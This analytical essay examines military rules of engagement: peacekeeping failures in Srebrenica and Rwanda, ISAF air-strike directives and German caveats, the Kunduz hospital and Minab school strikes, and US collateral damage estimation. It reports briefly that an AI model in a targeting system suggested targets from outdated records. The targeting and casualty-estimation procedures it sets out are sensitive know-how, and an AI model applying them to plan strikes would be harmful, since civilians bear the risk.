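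The Dutch at Srebrenica could not have held off the Serb army by themselves, and the light option relied on NATO aircraft to support them. Paragraph 10 of resolution 836 had provided for air power since 1993. At the end of August 1995, after another attack on Sarajevo, NATO began Operation Deliberate Force, the bombing campaign that ended more than three years of Serb shelling of the city. Comparing this campaign with the refusal to use air power in July is not quite fair to the officers who refused, because bombing was less dangerous for the UN by August. UNPROFOR's commander in Bosnia had been pulling his troops out of places where the Serbs could take them hostage.

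The explanations also reinforce one another. After the deaths of American and Pakistani peacekeepers in Somalia in 1993, governments wanted small missions with modest tasks. UN officials then read the mandates cautiously because they knew the troops were weak and the Council would not send more. Boutros-Ghali argued in 1995 that nothing was more dangerous for a peacekeeping force than to order it to fight without the arms and supplies to do so. He was right, but a force that everyone expects not to fight is unlikely to get those arms and supplies.

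The refusals hardest to explain by the wording of the rules or the weakness of the forces came from people who had the authority and some means to act. They include Riza's instruction on 7 April, the departure from the school and the rejection of air support on 6 July. Each official could point to a real risk to his own people, so even these refusals were not simple cowardice. But that risk decided the matter each time, although no text required it to.

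The UN's next rules for Rwanda required less of its peacekeepers. In May 1994 UNAMIR asked for the power "to take effective and speedy measures to stop the killings of innocent civilians". The paper that officials gave the Council referred instead to safe conditions for people in need, and allowed force only in self-defense. Later versions of the rules for the enlarged mission omitted paragraph 17, although UN headquarters had not objected to it when Dallaire sent it again after the genocide began. The Council approved 5,500 troops on 17 May, but the full force arrived only several months later, when the genocide was over.

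### Whether a permission can carry a duty

A soldier who is only permitted to shoot does not disobey his orders by holding fire. A duty to shoot must come from something else, such as a direct order, a law or a promise.

Paragraph 17 was an attempt to write the duty into the ROE themselves, but it did not assign the duty to anyone in particular. Every soldier can obey a ban on killing prisoners by doing nothing, but a duty to stop executions has to be divided among units, because a platoon that goes to one house leaves another unguarded, and UNAMIR received hundreds of calls for help. The phrase "all available means" also leaves a reluctant officer free to decide that he has none. For the rule to work, commanders therefore had to order particular units to protect particular people. The United Nations inquiry found little sign that commanders had given their units "conscious and consistent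 orders" about protecting civilians.

Law can also impose a duty, but governments may avoid triggering it. The states that joined the Genocide Convention of 1948 undertook to prevent and punish genocide. In the United Nations' *Statement on Receiving the Report of the Independent Inquiry* (1999), Annan accepted that the UN and its members had failed to do so in Rwanda. During the killing, several governments were reluctant to use the word "genocide", and the inquiry attributed this to their unwillingness to act. A rule that describes what a soldier can see, such as men shooting prisoners at a roadblock, is harder to avoid in this way than one that depends on proving the killers' intent to destroy a people.

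The strongest reason the peacekeepers had a duty to protect people in these cases is that they had led those people to rely on them. A force that accepts such trust owes people more than one that merely has permission to help them. The refugees went to the school because they believed UNAMIR would protect them, and the inquiry found that such trust sometimes put people in greater danger. The Bosniacs at Srebrenica had given up weapons. Annan described the victims there as people who "had been led to believe" that the UN would keep them safe, in a statement on the fifth anniversary of the town's fall (United Nations, 2000).

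The 300 infantrymen were not therefore obliged to fight tanks to the death, because duties have limits and a commander also owes something to his own soldiers. But people who depend on a force are at least entitled to the truth. If the Belgians had admitted that they were leaving, some of the refugees might have had a chance to hide or run, though a poor one with the militia at the gates.

A drafter could write part of this duty as a limiting rule that no unit may leave a place where civilians have taken shelter with it unless the force commander agrees. A lieutenant could follow the rule without judging anyone's intent, and a computer could check whether the commander had agreed. The commander would still have to judge when to leave, and might have no good choice. At the school, the rule would have required the Belgians to ask Dallaire first. It is doubtful that they would have obeyed him,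 since he told the inquiry that the Belgian troops in UNAMIR had begun taking orders from their own country's evacuation force.

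## Afghanistan 2009: rules set by strategy and by national politics

The Belgian peacekeepers in Kigali belonged to a UN force but ended up taking orders from their own country. Governments also kept control over the troops they sent to the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan. ISAF's rules on force came partly from its commander's plan for winning the war and partly from domestic politics in the contributing countries. Someone could object that such rules are not evidence about moral codes. If a general bans a kind of air strike because it is losing him the war, the ban may be purely practical, like a ban on wasting fuel.

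### A general's directive on air strikes

In May 2009, during a long firefight at the village of Garani, American aircraft killed at least 26 civilians. US Central Command investigated and concluded that the strikes were lawful. It still recommended that troops facing no direct or imminent threat treat sparing civilians as "a fundamental aspect of mission success", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009).

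General Stanley McChrystal took command of ISAF on 15 June, and NATO released part of his new Tactical Directive on 6 July. He ordered commanders to "scrutinize and limit" air support against houses and other places where it would probably kill civilians, and allowed them to bomb residential compounds only under very limited conditions. "We must avoid the trap of winning tactical victories, but suffering strategic defeats", he explained, as quoted by the U.S. Air Force. By a strategic defeat he meant killing so many people, or destroying so much, that Afghans turned against ISAF.

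Under McChrystal's directive, the leader of a patrol taking fire from a walled house might have to let the gunmen go, even if bombing the house would have been lawful.

The tighter limits that McChrystal made part of his strategy brought ISAF into line with procedures that Britain's Royal Air Force had long followed, senior British officers told AIN (2009), an aviation news service. One of them summed up the principle as "if there is doubt, there is no doubt", meaning that the crew does not release the weapon. This principle is hard to program because a crew always has some doubt, and somebody has to decide how much is too much.

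General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in the summer of 2010 and issued his own version of the directive on 4 August. It set a stricter-sounding test, quoted in Stars and Stripes: the commander approving a strike "must determine that no civilians are present". If he could not, the directive prohibited the strike, with two exceptions. The legal test has the commander weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, whereas Petraeus's test has him find out whether any civilians are there. If he expects one civilian death and a large military gain, the legal test may allow a strike that Petraeus's test rules out. Petraeus's test would be easier for a machine to apply in one respect, because it involves no weighing, but neither a machine nor a pilot can see through a roof to check for civilians.

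Petraeus also barred his subordinates from restricting the guidance further without his approval, according to DVIDS's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive*. Presumably he thought some had tightened the rules too much, and soldiers at the bottom of the chain would have been subject to every restriction added above them.

Petraeus issued another version of the directive in July 2011, and by November his successor, General John Allen, had revised it again, "putting his own personal stamp" on the campaign in the words of ISAF (2011). That made four versions in under two and a half years, though the changes may have been small. Military officials admitted that most of the 2010 text repeated McChrystal's, and Tad Oelstrom, a retired Air Force general at Harvard, told RFE/RL that he saw "very little difference" between the two.

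### Whether the strategic reason was true

McChrystal's reasoning rested on the factual claim that killing civilians makes more enemies. Condra, Felter and colleagues tested this claim in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010). They matched Afghan districts that had similar earlier trends in violence and compared what insurgents did after ISAF killed civilians in some of them.

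According to a press report copied to the military forum Army.ca, each civilian killed by ISAF predicted another 0.03 attacks per 1,000 inhabitants in the same area over the next six weeks. In a district of 83,000 people, the average of two civilian deaths led to six more attacks (five if calculated from the rounded coefficient). Errant strikes in other areas had no such effect, so the researchers ruled out propaganda as the explanation and concluded that the deaths made more local people willing to fight.

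Condra and colleagues found no similar reaction in Iraq. But in 2012 two of them, Condra and Shapiro, reported that insurgent violence there rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed them. The claim therefore has good support in Afghanistan, but the evidence on Iraq has shifted. These studies don't test the directive itself. To judge it, commanders would also need to know how many deaths it prevented and how many insurgents escaped because of it.

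Total civilian deaths cannot show whether the directive on NATO's air strikes worked, because it directly affects only the deaths that NATO causes. The total could rise even if the directive was working well. In August 2010, ISAF (2010) acknowledged UN data showing that insurgents were killing more civilians, and said its own figures showed the same.

The effect on the troops is even harder to measure. Time (2010) reported that American soldiers complained the rules put them in greater danger. Soldiers pinned down by fire from a house could tell when a bomb was withheld, but not whether the rules had prevented ambushes by leaving fewer people with dead relatives to avenge. Comparing casualties before and after July 2009 wouldn't settle the matter, because insurgents were already attacking more often that year. German troops in the north, for example, had come under more frequent attack since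 January.

The law had left open how much extra danger NATO's aircrews should accept over Kosovo to protect civilians. McChrystal settled the same question for his own force. He gave a strategic reason, but his decision was also a moral one because it determined who would bear the risk.

### Caveats and the German pocket card

A coalition general controls only part of the rules, because each government can add national caveats, which restrict how the coalition may use that country's troops. German soldiers carried their national rules on a pocket card. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, describes the card as a short text that translates an international mandate into rules on shooting, proportionality and forbidden acts. Commanders instruct soldiers in the card, so its directions bind them as orders.

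For years German soldiers in Afghanistan could use deadly force only against someone who was attacking them or about to attack, although nothing in the mandate limited them to self-defense, according to DW (2009). They could not pursue fleeing Taliban fighters, UPI (2009) reported. After three German soldiers died in June 2009, the defense ministry rewrote the card that set out these rules. The new version, dated 24 July, let soldiers use force pre-emptively. It reached them during what was then the largest German offensive in the north, involving about 300 German and 900 Afghan troops, according to DW (2009).

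Rainer Stinner, a member of parliament for the Free Democrats, welcomed the new card and found it incomprehensible that soldiers had been given less authority than a policeman in Germany. But he accused the government of hiding a change of policy, telling reporters that the changes were "expansions, not clarifications" (The Local, *Bundeswehr shooting restrictions eased*, 2009). The defense minister, Franz Josef Jung, still refused to call the fighting a war.

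In a war a soldier may shoot a retreating enemy fighter, who could return the next day, but a policeman generally may not shoot a fleeing suspect who threatens nobody. The old card made sense if the Germans were doing something like police work, and for a long time the official line was that they were on a stabilization mission and not in combat. Schaller (2009), in *Rechtssicherheit im Auslandseinsatz*, notes that by December a new minister was speaking of "war-like conditions". Whether a German soldier could shoot a man who was running away therefore depended on what Berlin was prepared to call the mission.

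A caveat can exist without appearing on any list that the coalition keeps. A document in the Bundestag's inquiry papers, written after the card changed, states that Germany had no reservations on file with NATO at the time, but that German soldiers had to observe the national limits in the parliament's mandate when applying ISAF's rules.

In a policy brief, the political scientist Saideman (2009) described caveats as a sign of "profound differences among NATO countries on the use of force", which fits the view that they are national moral codes. But in *Comparing Caveats*, Saideman and David Auerswald (2011) found that political institutions explained the restrictions of Canada, France and Germany better than public opinion, the level of threat or strategic culture did. In *NATO in Afghanistan*, Auerswald and Saideman (2014) drew on more than 250 interviews and contrasted coalition governments,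 such as those of Germany and the Netherlands, with presidential systems and single-party governments.

A coalition government might produce caveats because several parties have to agree to send troops, and a reluctant partner can ask for limits on what the troops do in return for its votes. The wording of a rule made this way reflects a bargain more than anyone's considered view about killing. Some of the parties may have had moral reasons for their demands, but nobody could recover those reasons from the card. Strict rules do not come only from coalitions. The RAF's principle about doubt came from a country that Auerswald and Saideman class with the single-party governments.

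### The tankers near Kunduz

On 3 September 2009 insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the river. According to Kuplewatzky (2021), *Hanan v Germany and the extraterritorial application of the ECHR*, a German colonel learned of the hijacking from a tip-off and believed that only insurgents were at the scene. On 4 September he ordered an air strike.

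Accounts of the toll differ, and not all count the same thing. Just Security reports around a hundred civilians killed and injured. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Hanan v. Germany* reports that several dozen civilians were among the dead, including two brothers, Abdul Bayan and Nesarullah, aged 12 and 8.

The colonel was working under two recent policy changes with opposite effects. The German card, six weeks old, gave soldiers more freedom to attack first. McChrystal's directive, two months old, instructed commanders to hold back wherever a strike would probably kill civilians. The strictest part of the directive covered residential compounds, so by its wording it did not apply to the sand bank. The general instruction applied only if the colonel had reason to expect civilians there, and he thought there were none.

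If the colonel had been right about who was there, the strike would have been easy to defend under either text. His error was factual, and a machine told that only insurgents were present would have made it too. A rule against bombing a crowd on a tip unless someone has seen who is in it could have reduced the risk. Petraeus's later test, which required the commander to establish that no civilians were present, comes close to such a rule. The rule would have required the colonel to have less confidence in his source, but not to exercise better moral judgment.

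The boys' father took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. According to the extracts in ICRC's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*, he argued that Germany had failed to investigate the bombing effectively, as the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention requires. He did not ask the court to rule on the bombing itself. Germany denied that the Convention applied. The judges disagreed, partly because Germany had kept exclusive jurisdiction over its troops for serious crimes. But they held unanimously that its investigation had been good enough, according to the court's summary in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021).

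The ruling disappointed the group that had brought the case, although ECCHR's *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility* (2021) welcomed the finding that Germany had a duty to investigate. That duty can still apply however much a government loosens the rules on its soldiers' pocket cards. When a strike kills children, the government may still have to find out what the man who ordered it knew.

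### "Stupid rules of engagement"

The United States later turned McChrystal's concern into standing policy. In 2021 the monitoring group Airwars estimated that US operations had killed more than 20,000 civilians since 2001. Congress had already ordered the Pentagon in 2018 to write a policy on civilian harm, Just Security recounts, and a detailed plan followed in 2022. The plan placed staff in the regional commands to study civilian life around possible targets, and some of them argued against proposed strikes. Garamone's Pentagon article on the resulting instruction, *DOD Issues Civilian Harm Mitigation, Response Instruction*, traced the idea to McChrystal in 2009.

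Pete Hegseth became defense secretary in early 2025 and asked the top commanders about cutting the civilian-protection program, offering them a 65 percent cut in staff, a small office in Washington, or abolition. Nine commanders chose the 65 percent cut, the option that kept the most of the program, and two rejected all three, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command warned that cuts would bring an "increased risk of target misidentification", but the Army's acting secretary called the program redundant.

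Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff from just under 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command said it needed at least nine of its 16 staff but kept one. The Pentagon's center for civilian protection shrank from 40 people to nine within the year, and The Intercept (2026) reports that it scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. In September 2025 Hegseth told generals and admirals, "We don't fight with stupid rules of engagement", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Hegseth and His Anti-Woke Military*. He repeated the phrase on 2 March 2026 at a briefing covered by PBS News, the first after the strikes on Iran began.

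Hegseth's case has some merit. The New Republic quotes him promising a force that does not "waste time, or lives", and soldiers in Afghanistan had said that strict rules made them less safe. McChrystal's reason for restraint also applies poorly to Iran. He was trying to win over villagers among whom his troops had to live, whereas aircraft over Iran were destroying missiles and ships. A secretary who valued restraint only for its effect on recruitment could drop it in Iran without being inconsistent.

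He has the authority to drop rules stricter than the law, but Human Rights Watch (2026) objected that he had also weakened the means of complying with the law, for example by replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The effect on civilians is hard to isolate. By the Pentagon's count, an air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025 killed 153 civilians and wounded 243. But most of the deaths came from two strikes, and the Pentagon was still reducing the staff months later.

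Some of the policy has begun to return. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed restarting the program with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders backed him. On 26 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told his forces that the law of armed conflict "is not a constraint on our lethality" (Breaking Defense, *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians*, 2026). Yet in September the United States sent no delegation to a NATO meeting on protecting civilians, which was part of an effort it had helped to found (Allam and Rose, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, 2026).

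### Policy rules and a moral floor

The history of these rules supports the objection that ROE are merely policy. The rule on bombing houses changed with the commander, the rule on fleeing Taliban changed after a bad month for the German army, and the American rules became less restrictive after an election. The morality of killing a family in its home did not change with them, so the rules cannot all have stated what morality requires.

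That is a sound argument against treating any version as a complete code, but it doesn't show that the rules had no moral content. A single principle can call for different rules when the facts differ. A commander who may kill civilians only if the military advantage justifies it might learn that two civilian deaths will bring six more attacks on his troops and their Afghan neighbors. A strike would then bring less advantage than he thought, so one that looked proportionate may no longer be. He should tighten his rule, for both strategic and moral reasons.

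The American plan of 2022 gave both reasons for protecting civilians, calling it "a strategic priority as well as a moral imperative". An essay in Responsible Statecraft (2022) questions this pairing, arguing that humane rules can make endless wars look legitimate. One way to tell whether the moral reason makes a difference is to look at cases where the strategic one is missing. If Condra and colleagues' first result for Iraq had held up, a commander who cared only about insurgent recruitment would have had no reason to spare Iraqis. Such a commander would also have no reason to spare people whose deaths nobody would hear about.

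The law still bans attacks on civilians and excessive harm to them, and these limits are the moral minimum for any policy rule. McChrystal's restrictions were much stricter than that minimum. The new German card moved closer to it without falling below it, and so, on paper, did Hegseth's "maximum authorities". The commanders who defended the civilian-harm program mostly argued that it made them more accurate, but this is weak evidence of their motives, since they were writing to a man who thought the moral argument was "woke".

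Protection for civilians can still weaken without any change to the written minimum. In 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, still listed its 2023 instruction on civilian harm as guidance, in the same report that recorded the staff cuts (Department of War, 2026). But a commander judges whether civilian harm would be "excessive" from an estimate of who is in the building. If the staff who would have told him about the family upstairs have lost their jobs, he can apply the same rule in good faith and approve a strike that he would once have refused.

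## The Kunduz hospital strike of 2015 and the Minab school strike of 2026: no-strike lists and control of fire by map

Lines on a map and lists of buildings are the military rules closest to Kaplow's speed limit. Yet in October 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, although the hospital was on the US no-strike list. On 28 February 2026 missiles, almost certainly American, hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on a site that once belonged to a naval base.

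### Lines and areas on a map

US doctrine calls the lines and areas fire support coordination measures. Commanders draw them mainly to keep units from shelling one another and to let units fire quickly where there is no such danger.

Some measures make firing easier. Beyond a coordinated fire line, artillery may fire at any time without asking the headquarters that drew the line. The fire support coordination line usually lies farther out and matters most to aircraft. To attack short of it, a pilot must coordinate with the ground commander who drew it, whose troops may be close by. Beyond it, he coordinates only with other commanders whom the attack would affect, and in exceptional circumstances he may attack even if he cannot reach them.

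Other measures restrict fire. In a restrictive fire area, a headquarters sets particular limits, such as a ban on cluster munitions, and units must ask permission to exceed them. A no-fire area, the strictest measure, forbids both firing into it and letting the effects of fire, such as shell fragments, reach it. The headquarters that drew the area can approve an exception for a particular mission, and a unit attacked from inside it may decide for itself to fire back in self-defense.

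Computers already apply most of these map-based controls. The US Army's artillery software, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, compares the coordinates of a proposed target with the stored lines and areas and warns the operator if they conflict. This check works without any record that an officer drew a no-fire area around a village, or that people still live there.

### The no-strike list and the restricted target list

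A no-strike list is a database of places and objects that the law or the ROE protect from attack, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies and refugee camps. A restricted target list contains legitimate military targets with conditions attached. A commander might forbid destroying a bridge before his troops have crossed it, or protect an enemy radio station because his intelligence staff are listening to it. Ignoring such a condition means disobeying the commander, whereas bombing a hospital on the no-strike list may also break the law of armed conflict.

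Each regional US command keeps the no-strike list for its part of the world. Intelligence staff add sites they find in satellite images and other records, and they take nominations from other government agencies, the United Nations and aid organizations, which often send the coordinates of their own buildings. An unlisted clinic has the same legal protection as a listed one, so a machine that treated every unlisted building as a permitted target would misread the list.

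A school can lose its protection and become a lawful target if the enemy uses it for military purposes, under the same test as any other building. A hospital loses its protection only if it is used, outside its medical work, for acts harmful to the attacking side. Even then, the attacker must first give a warning, with reasonable time to comply where appropriate, and may attack only if the hospital ignores it. Treating wounded enemy fighters does not count as a harmful act. Deciding whether to remove a site from the no-strike list therefore requires the kind of judgment that a gunner following the list does not have to make.

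### The hospital in Kunduz

The Taliban captured Kunduz at the end of September 2015. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, ran a trauma hospital there and sent its coordinates to US and Afghan officials again on 29 September. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, announced the main findings of the American investigation into the strike that November. US Central Command published a redacted report in April 2016.

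On the night of 2 October an AC-130 gunship, an armed transport aircraft that circles its target, took off early because of a report that troops were under fire. The crew left without their usual briefing or the no-strike list. The aircraft's electronics then failed, so nobody could send the crew messages or see their video.

Afghan special forces wanted an attack on a former intelligence headquarters that they believed the Taliban had occupied. American special forces on the ground passed its coordinates to the aircraft. The crew had moved several miles away after someone fired a missile at them, and the distance made their targeting systems less accurate. The coordinates led the system to an open field more than 300 meters from the right building. The crew knew the target was a large building near a field, so they looked for one and found the hospital.

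The crew had several chances to notice the mistake. When the aircraft returned to its normal orbit, the system pointed to the correct building, but they trusted the description instead. They saw no hostile activity at the hospital. The American commander on the ground could not see either building and was relying on what the Afghans told him. One minute before firing, the crew reported the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram air base. Officers there had the no-strike list, but nobody realized the coordinates matched an entry on it.

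The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF telephoned Bagram at about 2:20, but the officers and the commander on the ground did not understand what had happened until 2:37, after the aircraft had stopped firing. By MSF's timeline, the attack lasted about an hour. It killed 42 people: 24 patients, 14 MSF staff and four people looking after patients.

Some Afghan officials defended the attack by claiming that Taliban fighters had been using the hospital. MSF denied that any armed fighters had been inside. Even if the officials had been right, the law required a warning, and the hospital received none.

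The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with penalties including removal from command, letters of reprimand and retraining. Nobody faced a criminal trial. Central Command acknowledged that some of its personnel had broken the ROE and the law of armed conflict. Its commander, General Joseph Votel, said the failures were not a war crime because that label is typically reserved for intentional acts. Meinie Nicolai, a president of MSF, rejected the view that a grave breach of the law has to be intentional. She called the announcement "an admission of an uncontrolled military operation in a densely populated urban area". MSF repeated its demand for an independent inquiry, which neither government accepted.

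The no-strike list correctly included the Kunduz hospital, so the attack is not evidence that the rule needed another exception. The crew did not receive the list, and the officers who had it did not consult it in time. The crew could still have met the standard of positive identification by asking why the coordinates and the description disagreed.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School stood on the same block as buildings of the naval branch of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Missiles hit the school on the first day of the US and Israeli attack on Iran.

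Iranian state media first claimed that 168 children and 14 teachers had died. The local prosecutor's final count, reported by DeCamp (2026) in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, was 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Many early reports said the school was for girls, but 73 of the dead pupils were boys. Independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

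The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. The investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and Iranian state media showed Tomahawk fragments from the site, according to ProPublica. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. President Trump at first denied American responsibility. According to unnamed sources cited by Reuters (2026) and others, an initial US military inquiry had found by 11 March that American forces were probably responsible.

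The Pentagon then opened a formal fact-finding inquiry under Army Regulation 15-6, Lawfare reports, but has published none of the results. In October, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November midterms, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was still under way. On 22 November the Russian news site 72news.ru, drawing on reporting by The Atlantic, said that the government had still not named a cause. Central Command published its report on Kunduz less than seven months after that strike.

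The most authoritative public finding comes from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces hit the school and that the attack was indiscriminate, which is a war crime. It also found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and saw no evidence of military use (Reuters, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). In March Hegseth alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks, but Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that month that nobody had offered evidence of a military objective at or near this one. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the mission's report does not bind any government.

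The mission also concluded that the Americans had been reckless. It said they relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without adequately verifying it, though they knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. Both statements could be true, since a reckless attacker need not intend to kill children. The disagreement resembles the one between Votel and Nicolai. A White House spokeswoman denounced the UN Human Rights Council, which had commissioned the mission, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

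### How the building remained a target

Most public information about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously about the unpublished inquiry. They describe an old record that nobody corrected.

The school building was originally part of the naval base. It was fenced off at some point between 2013 and 2016, according to a visual investigation by The New York Times (2026). Satellite images from 2018 show painted walls, a football pitch and children's play markings. The school also had its own website.

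An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database that planners used to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Before the war, staff updated the records on mobile and more dangerous targets first and those on fixed sites last. The planners' targeting platform displayed alerts that some information needed rechecking, but senior officers set the alerts aside in their hurry to begin, according to CNN's sources cited in Aydogan (2026), *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*.

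Speed and staff cuts also contributed. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg's sources said planners had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and now did much of the work in minutes with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System software. Nobody from the civilian-harm teams that Hegseth had cut reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

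These officials blame an old record of a naval building, while the UN mission describes a report about a commander. Planners may have had both the record and the report, but the remedies are different. An up-to-date database would have shown that the building was a school, but not whether a commander was visiting. In both accounts, the people who approved the strike did not find out what the building was on the day of the attack.

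A wrong record does not make an attack lawful. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and Amnesty International argues that relying on outdated intelligence about a building that had long been a school would seriously violate this duty. Since 2023, the US military's manual on the law of war has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates otherwise. That presumption may not have helped in Minab, because the information available, an old record, indicated that the building was naval.

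### Facts that go out of date

A no-strike list or a line on a map preserves its makers' judgment for others to use, but it also preserves the facts they relied on, which can become outdated. The building in Minab changed between 2013 and 2026, while the law on attacking schools stayed the same. An open standard at least requires the person applying it to look at the current situation, whereas someone working from a list can feel that he has already checked.

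A similar error occurred in May 1999, during the Kosovo war, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that July that officers had used a flawed method to locate the agency, and that none of the databases used to validate targets contained the embassy's correct address. The embassy had moved in 1996. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the right one and told colleagues, but his doubts did not reach the people who could have stopped the attack.

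The officer in 1999 and the analyst in 2019 both noticed the error, but the organization had no reliable way to get their doubts to the person who approved the strike. A commander can write a rule to fix this, for example by requiring a halt whenever anyone records a doubt about a target. But a large staff will record many doubts, most of them mistaken, so the rule would also cause many unnecessary halts.

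### Errors that software would catch or repeat

Software at Bagram would probably have prevented the Kunduz attack. The crew sent the hospital's coordinates there a minute before firing, and a program could have compared them with the no-strike list in far less time. Artillery software already makes the same check against no-fire areas.

It is less clear that software would have done better on the aircraft itself. A program that trusted the coordinates over the description would first have aimed at an empty field and later at the right building. But coordinates can also be wrong. In December 2001 an American air controller in Afghanistan changed the battery in his GPS receiver, and when it restarted, it displayed his own position instead of the target's. The bomb fell there and killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. A description of the target, such as "a large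 building near a field", might have saved them by showing that the coordinates were wrong.

If the gunship had carried such a program but taken off without the no-strike list, the program would have found no conflict. Its designers would have to decide beforehand how it should treat a missing list, and they could not find the right setting in the list itself. If they locked the guns until the list arrived, the hospital would have survived, but on another night troops under attack might wait for help while someone tried to load the file.

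In Minab, a program that checked the target only against the main database would have confirmed the mistake. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to find old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A model that reads records faster than people can will also pass on more wrong records, unless someone has instructed it to check them for errors.

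Software could catch errors like this one. The military already had image-comparison programs that can find new walls and entrances by comparing satellite pictures from different years. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that planners normally asked for this comparison only after a human reviewer had seen something odd. A reviewer with an old record and no older picture to compare had little reason to suspect anything. Running the comparison on every fixed target would catch changes without a reviewer having to suspect them first. After the attack, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies.

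No tool of this kind helps if officers may ignore its warnings without giving a reason. According to CNN's sources, the system had in effect already flagged the records as old. A commander could turn the alert into a limiting rule that nobody may strike a fixed site without a recent look at it. A computer could enforce this by comparing two dates. The delay would often do little harm, because a building will still be there the next day, though commanders also want surprise on the first day of a war. Someone would need the authority to make exceptions, and would be under the most pressure to grant them when a thousand targets were waiting.

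## Mosul 2017: casualty estimates and who may approve a strike

Even if planners know exactly what a building is, they must still judge whether attacking it would cause excessive civilian harm. The US military has turned part of that judgment into a procedure called collateral damage estimation, in which analysts predict the civilian harm from a planned strike. The ROE specify how senior an officer must be to approve a strike with that much predicted harm.

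### The five levels

The method is public in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009). Stanley McChrystal signed it as director of the Joint Staff, four months before he took command in Afghanistan. Some details may have changed in later editions, and the Joint Chiefs' August 2026 course syllabus cites one from July 2024. Analysts qualify in five days under that syllabus.

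The method consists of five questions. Is the attacker reasonably certain that the target is legitimate? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method spare them and still achieve the attack's purpose? If not, how many civilians would the attack injure or kill? Would that harm be excessive, and do the ROE require a higher commander to decide?

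To answer the middle questions, the analyst works through up to five levels. At each of the first four, he draws a zone around the target, wide enough to cover the weapon's effects and likely error, and looks for civilians and protected buildings inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and he can usually stop. Otherwise it is "high", and he moves to the next level, where tighter limits on the weapon make the zone smaller.

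- Level 1 covers almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory.
- Level 2 covers precision-guided weapons only.
- Level 3 covers one particular warhead, sometimes with a delayed fuse so that the bomb buries itself before exploding.
- Level 4 covers bombs that explode underground or inside the target building, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments.
- Level 5 is an estimate of how many civilians the strike would injure or kill.

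At the first three levels, "low" means that a person standing in the open in summer clothing would have less than a 10 percent chance of a serious or fatal wound. Choosing 10 percent, rather than 2 or 20, was a moral judgment that now applies to every target, and an analyst who looks up a radius in the table may not notice that the radius depends on it.

The Joint Chiefs warn against treating the results as "ground truth". The method assumes that the weapon works and the crew delivers it correctly, and it ignores unpredictable passers-by. Analysts should use images no more than 90 days old, or 180 if nothing suggests that the area has changed. The Joint Chiefs also note that most incidents of civilian harm came from misidentified targets, which calculating a blast radius cannot prevent.

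### An invented strike

The real distances are secret, so every number in this example is invented. A militia assembles rockets in a workshop. Two families live in a house 20 meters away, and a school is 400 meters away.

At Level 1 the zone reaches 700 meters and includes the house and the school, so the estimate is high. At Level 2 the zone shrinks to 250 meters, which excludes the school but not the house. Using a 500-pound bomb with a delayed fuse reduces it to 60 meters at Level 3, and setting the bomb to explode inside the workshop reduces it to 25 meters at Level 4. The house is still inside the zone, so the analyst has to estimate casualties. His table gives three people per 1,000 square feet by day and six at night. The house has 2,000 square feet, so he expects six people by day and twelve at night. If he assumes the blast would hurt half of them, he would estimate three civilian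 casualties from a strike at noon and six from one at midnight.

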